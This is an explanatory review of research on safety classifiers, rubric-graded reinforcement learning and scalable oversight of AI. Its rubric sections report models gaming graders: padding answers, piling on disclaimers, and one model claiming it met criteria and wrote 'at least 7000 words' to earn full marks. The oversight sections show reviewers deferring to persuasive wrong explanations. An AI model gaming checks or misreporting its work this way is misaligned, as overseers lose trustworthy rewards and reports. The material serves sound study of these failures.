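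The method made labels more consistent. On real chatbot conversations, two models reading a one-paragraph definition of harassment disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 cases per 1,000. With the full constitution, they disagreed in 0.4. This 57-fold drop was the largest improvement, and some of the others were small. People given the same constitutions agreed less than the models did. On 392 test conversations, three people were not unanimous about non-violent crime in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models.

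Berlin and Swanda think people relied on intuition because the documents were too long to keep in mind. In one example, a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four human labellers didn't flag the request, and about 100 cases were similar. The three were wrong if the label should record what the document says, but their votes are evidence that the document is too broad if the label should record what a reviewer would uphold.

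Human verdicts also revealed a fault in the harassment constitution. Its first version didn't count political criticism of public figures as harassment, and on the test conversations it missed 26 cases, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four labellers had marked 23 of the 26 as harassment. Later revisions cut the share of missed cases from 65% to 48%. As with the hate speech guidelines, agreement about a clear text doesn't show that the text is right.

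### Writing down both sides of the boundary

Sharma and colleagues listed harmless topics separately from harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier whose constitution pairs each of its 29 harmful policies with the closest legitimate uses. Arson, for example, is paired with fire investigation, and both involve words such as "accelerant". A language model writes a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but different purposes, so the classifier can't succeed by spotting suspicious words.

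Almost half of the 1.26 million training examples are harmless requests close to a boundary. The smaller of two versions, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public tests, against 87.0 for the best competing model. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). The competitors differ in their training data and much else, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

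The developers then reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent mistakes and concluded that the test labels were wrong in 51.5% of them. Most of these were requests labeled harmful in the tests, such as "Write a plan for world domination". Many reviewers would agree with the developers about that example. But the developers judged every case against the same constitution that had produced the training data, so the review measures how well the classifier follows their constitution. They also reviewed only the disagreements, so cases that both the classifier and the test got wrong still count as successes.

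The boundary was less accurate in some languages than in others. On a separate multilingual test, the smaller model flagged roughly two-thirds of safe requests in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, so a Hindi speaker and an English speaker can get different verdicts under the same written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the errors to limited training data in those languages.

### Reading the policy at the time of use

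All the trained classifiers above learn a policy through examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy behind its labels and has to infer it. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take a policy and a piece of content, reason about them and return a verdict. A developer can change the policy by editing its text, without collecting new labels or retraining.

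The model still learns from human verdicts how to read policies in general. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. If those experts read rules generously or strictly, the tool may learn to do the same with a policy the experts have never seen.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model has to judge the same text under several policies and get every one right. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the larger model's parent, which lacked the additional training. These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies because one wrong judgment fails the whole test. With five policies,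 a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would pass only 47% of the tests.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Reading a policy afresh each time is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to find the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. Labels may work better because they reflect decisions nobody has written down. A long enough policy might include some of these decisions, but a developer who has the labels does not need to write them out.

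### Written instructions or past decisions?

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two kinds of guidance directly. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, split equally between random posts, posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful, similar posts it had not labelled, and posts from trusted organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post, with good agreement (kappa of 0.81), and a third settled disagreements.

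The researchers then gave general-purpose AI models either a written policy or a set of past decisions. The full policy contained 177 rules in about 3,000 words. The past decisions covered ten posts for each type of violation, plus ten safe posts. The researchers put these decisions in the prompt and did not train the models on them, so the experiment does not test OpenAI's claim about large sets of labels.

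On random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to about one post, and the two methods effectively tied for Gemini. Several weaker models did worse with examples. The open model Gemma 4 found more of the harmful posts with examples (92% instead of 67%), but more of the posts it flagged were harmless. The model has to process all the examples with every new post, which made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive to run and Gemma about 6.5 times slower.

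The examples were posts that Bluesky had labelled, and the researchers agreed that a post was harmful in only 83.7% of such cases. If the chosen examples were typical, these reviewers would not have upheld about one in six of the labels. With more reliable labels, the examples might have performed best.

Adding detailed rules to the written policy unexpectedly made models flag fewer posts. Given only the names and short descriptions of the violations, models flagged far more posts than people did. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Much of the benefit of the longer text came from keeping the models from blocking too much, as it did for the classifier with a list of permitted topics.

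Specialised safety models were less flexible. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on random posts with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies, scored 0.13, while the model it came from scored 0.35. Training a model to accept different policies therefore doesn't guarantee that it will apply a new one well.

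Majumdar and colleagues also looked at posts on which two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed under the same full policy. The models had often relied on different rules. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better, with "both" and "neither" as options. They agreed only weakly (kappa 0.27), and no better on which model had cited the more suitable rules. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers chose the same answer only 40% of the time. These were the hardest posts, and neither researcher was a professional moderator, so experts might agree more often. If they don't, the label for such a post will depend largely on which careful reviewer sees it.

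## Does grading against a rubric reward good work or a completed checklist?

A content filter gives one verdict on a message, but a chatbot's answer to a medical question can be accurate, incomplete and badly explained. Rubric grading scores separate criteria and adds up the marks. A high total is useful only if a reviewer who read the whole answer would also think well of it. Training can raise the total without improving the answer, because the model learns to gain marks in whatever way the rubric allows.

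### From criteria to a reward

Doctors wrote some of the best-known rubrics. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test chatbots, contains 5,000 health conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a user who asks how to fix their posture because their neck hurts. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and 6 for suggesting that the user text less and call more. It loses 5 if it doesn't explain which worsening symptoms need professional help.

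HealthBench collected about 48,000 criteria from clinicians, which few projects have the resources to do. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions. The model was given a question and usually a reference answer, then listed criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric requires the right formula, a dose of about 150 mEq over four hours and the reason for not giving the full calculated amount at once.

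Model-written rubrics can also inherit mistakes from the question. Another question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and counts an explanation of immulcifiers as important, so an answer that treats the word as real earns credit that an answer questioning it might lose.

To turn the marks into a reward, let cⱼ be 1 if the grader marks criterion j as met and 0 if not, and let wⱼ be its weight. The weighted sum is

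R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Dividing a score by the rubric's total weight puts short and long rubrics on the same scale. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, with each pitfall phrased as something the answer avoids. HealthBench subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points only, so a bad answer can score below zero. During training, the model writes several answers to each question (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment), and answers that score above the group's average become more likely.

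Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a single overall grade, for which the grader reads the whole rubric and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. That is closer to an endorsement label than the separate marks are, with a model as the reviewer. The overall grade generally gave better results than the weighted sum, and having a rubric in view helped:

| What the grader saw when giving an overall grade | Trained model's HealthBench score |
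|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. But HealthBench is itself a rubric test, so a model could do well on it by learning what rubrics tend to reward. More reassuringly, rubric training also improved accuracy on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% compared with overall grades given without a rubric. Neither test included a human judgment of whether the answers had improved as a whole.

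### When minor points outweigh the main one

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their baby has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when the baby needs urgent care and 2 points for each of five lesser items, such as fluids and how to take a temperature. One answer covers all the lesser items but omits urgent care, and scores 10/15. Another explains when to seek urgent care and covers two of the lesser items, and scores 9/15. Training on these scores would favour the first answer, even though most reviewers would prefer the second.

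Giving urgent care a higher weight would fix this case. If it is worth w points, the first answer scores 10/(w + 10) and the second (w + 4)/(w + 10), so the second scores higher once w is more than 6. But a longer rubric would need a higher weight, because the critical item has to outweigh all the extra minor items that the worse answer meets. The medical rubrics in RubricHub, a widely used collection, average about 30 criteria.

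The weighted sum also doesn't account for how hard each criterion is to meet. If pⱼ is the probability that the model meets criterion j, the expected reward is the sum of wⱼpⱼ divided by the total weight. A ten-point rise in any pⱼ therefore raises the expected reward in proportion to wⱼ, whether it took medical skill or a stock sentence about fluids. During training, the model will tend to learn the stock sentence first because it is easier.

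*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this incentive on real rubrics. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had a grader score them again. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than rewording an answer changed it.

### Graders that give too much credit

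The grader can also misapply the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical or science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the grading. On the model's answers before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

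Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
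| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, most of the new credit was for things the model had not done. The pattern was similar in medicine, where the HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept most of its improvement to the end. False credit also rose under the weak grader in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

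The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as giving a dose without the reason for it. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, instead of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

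The panel can be wrong too. When the researchers compared all the models with human experts on about 3,200 marks per subject, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with F1 scores of about 80. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be cases where the panel was too strict. The weak grader scored only 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which is independent evidence that it really was worse.

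Using several graders doesn't automatically help. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that changing the grader alone changed the results substantially, and that a plain average of graders did no better than the best single one. They got better results by giving confident graders more weight and skipping answers on which the graders disagreed strongly.

### Higher scores, worse answers

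Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the medical model that had trained under the strong grader. When the three panel members had the rubric in view, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
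|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight was for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. A rubric writer can easily list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add. These findings are correlations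 and don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

A rubric from RubricHub, which also supplied the rubrics for this experiment, shows that a checklist can require things irrelevant to the question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in full. The question is only at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the condition, each used at least twice.

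However, every judge in the comparison was a model, and models may share blind spots or favour text that resembles their own. Even the judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness and factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that standard, but it counts against the kind of answer that rubric training produces. No person compared the whole answers, and each setup had only one training run.

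The decline in overall quality was smaller with the strong grader than with the weak one, by about half in medicine and about four-fifths in science. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only a quarter of a point.

Other experiments give mixed results. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that some aspects of quality decline as the total score rises. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison without a rubric, using two other judges and a different model. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model in most pairs with a clear winner. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of such pairs and the other in 1%. In creative and other writing, both clearly preferred the trained model. The reversal is fairly well supported for medical advice, at least among model judges, but rubric training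 doesn't always produce it.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up points across criteria, which lets a model make up for missing an emergency by giving advice about fluids. The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

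In the fever example, suppose one group contains urgent care and two lesser items (9 points) and another contains the remaining three (6 points). The answer that omits urgent care now scores 6/15. The answer that includes it scores 9/15 if its two lesser items are in the same group as urgent care. If they are in the other group, the answer completes neither group and scores zero, so a poor grouping can make the reward worse.

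Grouping also changes how much reward the model gains by improving on each criterion. Suppose the model includes the urgent advice 20% of the time and each lesser item 90% of the time, independently. The expected reward from the first group is its share of the weight times the probability that all three criteria hold, or 9/15 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9. Raising the probability of urgent advice by one percentage point adds 0.49 percentage points to the expected reward, up from 0.33 under the weighted sum. The same increase for one of the lesser items in that group adds 0.11, down from 0.13.

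The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters using several versions of the reward and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
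|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by about 5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Neither shorter answers nor heavier weights helped much, but grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric also rewrites each group to describe what a good answer achieves and adds a clause on what would make the group fail, such as delaying urgent care. Compared with plain grouping,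 this gave a slightly higher average in medicine and a larger improvement in science.

A single overall grade did as well as ProRubric in medicine, which fits the results of Gunjal and colleagues. The benefit seems to come from having the grader consider criteria together, and how they are grouped may matter less. But with every version, the trained model scored well below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores, so it also rewarded its model for writing more, and the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The scores come from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Overall, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did, but it did noticeably less well on HealthBench's complex responses theme.

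### Changing the checklist at every step

Yang and colleagues keep the rubric but randomly ignore some of its criteria at each training step. They grade all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then raises the score only when that criterion is used. An answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage whichever criteria remain.

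GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, checked the results. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% and later averaged 28.2%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the later average to 30.1%. The improvement in science was larger, from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping 60% made the medical model slightly worse than using the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria didn't cover everything that mattered.

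These gains are less certain than they look, because nearly every setup was trained only once. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, in a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with it. A second run with dropout scored 23.1%, slightly below the score without it.

Many rubrics also state the same requirement twice. If training drops each copy independently with a probability of 50%, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time. Yang and colleagues report that dropping them together raised scores further in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again depends on the weaker of the two runs.

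Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak, and the best scores with and without it were similar. A developer who knew when to stop training could get much of the same benefit without dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to estimate that point that takes little compute. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak grader's reward kept rising.

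The same test suggests that much of a rubric score depends on knowing what is on the checklist. Showing the untrained medical model the rubric raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75. Training under the weak grader never raised the score above 0.38 when the model couldn't see the rubric.

### Claims without content

A model can also just write that it has done the work. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that had been told to maximise its rubric score, then trained it on rubric rewards. Asked to derive a formula in physics, the model described the steps it had supposedly taken and wrote that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave only 0.648 to another model's answer that wrote out actual formulas.

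By training step 600, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the first model's answers. When the researchers had the same grader regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for bare claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other model had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on its own drafts instead of imitating finished answers. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and regrading lowered its score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

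For their final tests, Wang and colleagues required a different grader to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion, and they checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. This catches empty claims, but the quoted text can still be false or irrelevant. They used the method only to evaluate finished models. A model trained against it might find a new way to satisfy the grader, such as writing a short, quotable sentence for each likely criterion.

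### Fixing the reward before training on it

Some loopholes are visible before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives this answer full marks. In their system, one model searches for bad answers that pass every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch them. Across nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics picked the known better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in a single pass.

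Another approach is to penalise padding without predicting its form. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines the usual rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. With equal weights, an answer that meets 80% of the rubric but is half padding scores 0.62, while one that meets 60% with 90% useful content scores 0.72. The grader must still judge what is necessary and correct, which is much of what the rubric was supposed to make easier.

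*RAR^2* (2026) deals with graders that give the same answer different marks on different attempts. Let v be a single mark and q the probability that the grader passes a given answer. The variation in marks then splits into two parts:

Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)].

A criterion's marks vary partly because of stable differences between answers and partly because the grader is inconsistent. The researchers estimate both by grading each answer several times, and ignore a criterion if its marks probably contain more noise than signal. Inconsistent criteria made up over 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, and filtering them out raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 49.7%. Making the grader always choose its most likely output made it more consistent, but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

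## Can AI help a reviewer judge work that is too hard to check alone?

A grader can apply a rubric only if it can tell whether each criterion is met. Some work is too hard for even a careful expert to judge, such as machine code, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem will take years to appear. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives these examples and proposes that AI systems trained on easier tasks could help people judge harder ones, a method called recursive reward modelling.

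### Training one model to help judge the next

The procedure starts with ordinary reward modelling, in which people's unaided ratings train the first model, A₁. People then use A₁ to help evaluate the work of a second model, A₂, on a harder task. Their assisted ratings train A₂, which helps them evaluate A₃, and so on. A₁ can help without doing A₂'s task, for example by summarising a long document, looking up background information or solving a small part of the problem for the reviewer.

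Suppose developers want a model to write fantasy novels. A person would have to read each novel before rating it, which is slow and expensive. In Leike and colleagues' example, AI helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the helpers by rating their work without AI help.

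In the terms used for endorsement labels, the help becomes part of what the reviewer sees:

Eₖ(x) = P(R approves of x | x, the record, help from Aₖ₋₁).

AI help brings the label closer to a considered judgement by showing the reviewer relevant evidence before they decide, but it also makes the label depend on the helper. If an AI's summary of a novel omits that a dead character returns without explanation, the reviewer may approve a book they would have rejected after reading it. Leike and colleagues expect the reviewer to do a smaller share of the evaluation in each round, so a growing share of the label comes from models.

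### Why evaluating has to be easier than producing

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. A novel has no equivalent test, so these problems support the assumption only by analogy for tasks like writing one.

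The assumption that an answer is easier to check than to produce fails for yes-or-no questions. If a model answers only "yes" when asked whether a contract is enforceable, the reviewer has to work out the law to know whether the answer is right. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds again if the model must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

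When evaluating work is no easier than producing it, the AI helper's task is as hard as the task it was meant to simplify, and people can't reliably train the helper either. Their ratings become guesses, and the reward model learns to predict those guesses.

The reviewer also has to divide up the evaluation without missing anything. If nobody checks whether the ending of the novel makes sense, training puts no pressure on the model to write a good one. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in rubrics that rarely penalised false or irrelevant material. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for anything left out.

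Small errors can add up too. Suppose a verdict depends on ten checks, each 95% reliable and independent of the others. The probability that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For all ten to be correct 95% of the time, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. If each of the ten checks rested on ten more, each also independent and 95% reliable, all 100 would be correct only 0.6% of the time.

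One wrong check won't always change the verdict, and checks can be repeated. If three independent helpers do each check and the majority decides, each result is 99.3% reliable and all ten are correct 93% of the time. But three copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them improves reliability much less. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate or whether training could be designed to dampen them.

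### Early experiments with assistance

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split book summarisation, which takes a person many hours to check, into smaller steps. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries until one remained. People could rate each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

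Later experiments tested whether AI could help with the evaluation itself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws planted by other people. However, the critiques sometimes left out problems that the models could detect when asked directly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) studied a model trained to critique code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

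### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than the work, a critique of the critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 graduates in China, most of them experienced data labellers. The tasks came from school, English and civil service exams, with 64 multiple-choice questions in each. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two people's answers, criticised them and gave their own answers. At the next level, participants read two of these critiques as well as the original answers.

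A single critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five times as much work as one answer. A fair baseline is therefore a majority vote among five people who answered directly.

| Task | One direct answer | Vote of five direct answers | Critique | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 82% | 83% | 91% |
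| Chinese reading | 72% | 80% | 79% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Civil service questions | 70% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from using more people. Critiques of critiques still beat the vote on every task, but with 64 questions, the advantage ranged from about one question on the figure puzzles to about six in mathematics. A third level, tested on two tasks, raised accuracy to 67% in English and 94% in mathematics.

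The same participants then reviewed work by AI models on harder questions, where the models did better than they did. These are the results for the larger of two models, Qwen2.5-72B:

| What the person or model saw | Mathematics: person | Mathematics: model | English: person | English: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 44% | 63% | 34% | 66% |
| Two of the model's answers | 69% | 62% | 67% | 66% |
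| Two of its critiques as well | 70% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| Two critiques of critiques as well | 66% | – | 72% | – |

People who read the model's answers got slightly more questions right than the model did, even though they did much worse on their own. That is encouraging for assisted review, but nearly all the improvement came from seeing the answers. Each further level of recursion helped in one subject and hurt in the other, so this is little evidence that deeper recursion helps people supervise a stronger model.

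The researchers also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Questions it always gets wrong are especially dangerous for a reviewer, who never sees a correct answer from the model to compare with the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with models as the critics, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only about 1% of the time when both answers it saw were wrong, and 55.5% of the time when one was right. More rounds of criticism barely changed these figures.

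### Deferring to the model

A reviewer who knows that a model is usually right may simply agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. The model was right 75% of the time, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right.

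In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot, and could change their answers. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% people would have reached by always accepting the model's direct answer.

Those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were right 73% of the time overall, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could have been chance. They were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a reviewer should see the best case against a verdict as well as the case for it.

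Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model had simply changed its answer. In 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong, as a more capable model may be.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers each and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each answer, and half the freelancers also received its list of points to check. For one Lojban translation, the list included looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

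| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explanation and online research | 74% |
| Explanation, online research and a list of points to check | 73% |
| GPT-4's answers alone | 75% |

The lists did not help, and among the first 67 participants, the group that had them did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought that when GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Often, though, most of the items were not useful in that way. People in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

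This is a problem for Leike and colleagues' reply about yes-or-no questions, because people here had an explanation, a search engine and 20 minutes, and did no better than the model. Labels from these reviewers would be no more accurate on average than the model's own answers, and they would make some of its errors look confirmed. Training on these labels would also reward explanations that persuade people, even when the explanations are wrong. However, the participants were not experts in these subjects, and both models are several generations old.

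An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people working with a model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less accurate on factual questions after longer conversations with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise deferred to the model.

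A reviewer can answer the questions they know and defer to a model on the rest, but this helps less as models improve. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%, five points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 96%, only one point more. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that when people were better than the AI system at a task, the combination usually beat both, but when the system was better, adding a person usually made the results worse.

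### Can a model stand in for the expert?

Leike and colleagues' other main example is a model that does research and writes papers, with a second model to review them. They thought this would be feasible because peer reviewers routinely assess research that takes much more skill to produce than to review. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

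The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. They recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one person felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs.

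The labels needed this preparation because the first verdicts were close to random. Before the discussions, two people agreed on the better proposal 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%, but agreement among judgements made with strong confidence had risen from 59% to 68%. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by making strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. Requiring a large gap in scores raised agreement further.

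Some disagreements were easy to resolve because one person had misread the proposal (17% of cases) or didn't know about relevant earlier work (9%). Others were harder because people had different expectations about how well a technique would work (23%) or gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty (21%). More time or better information might settle a disagreement about whether a technique will work, but not necessarily one about values.

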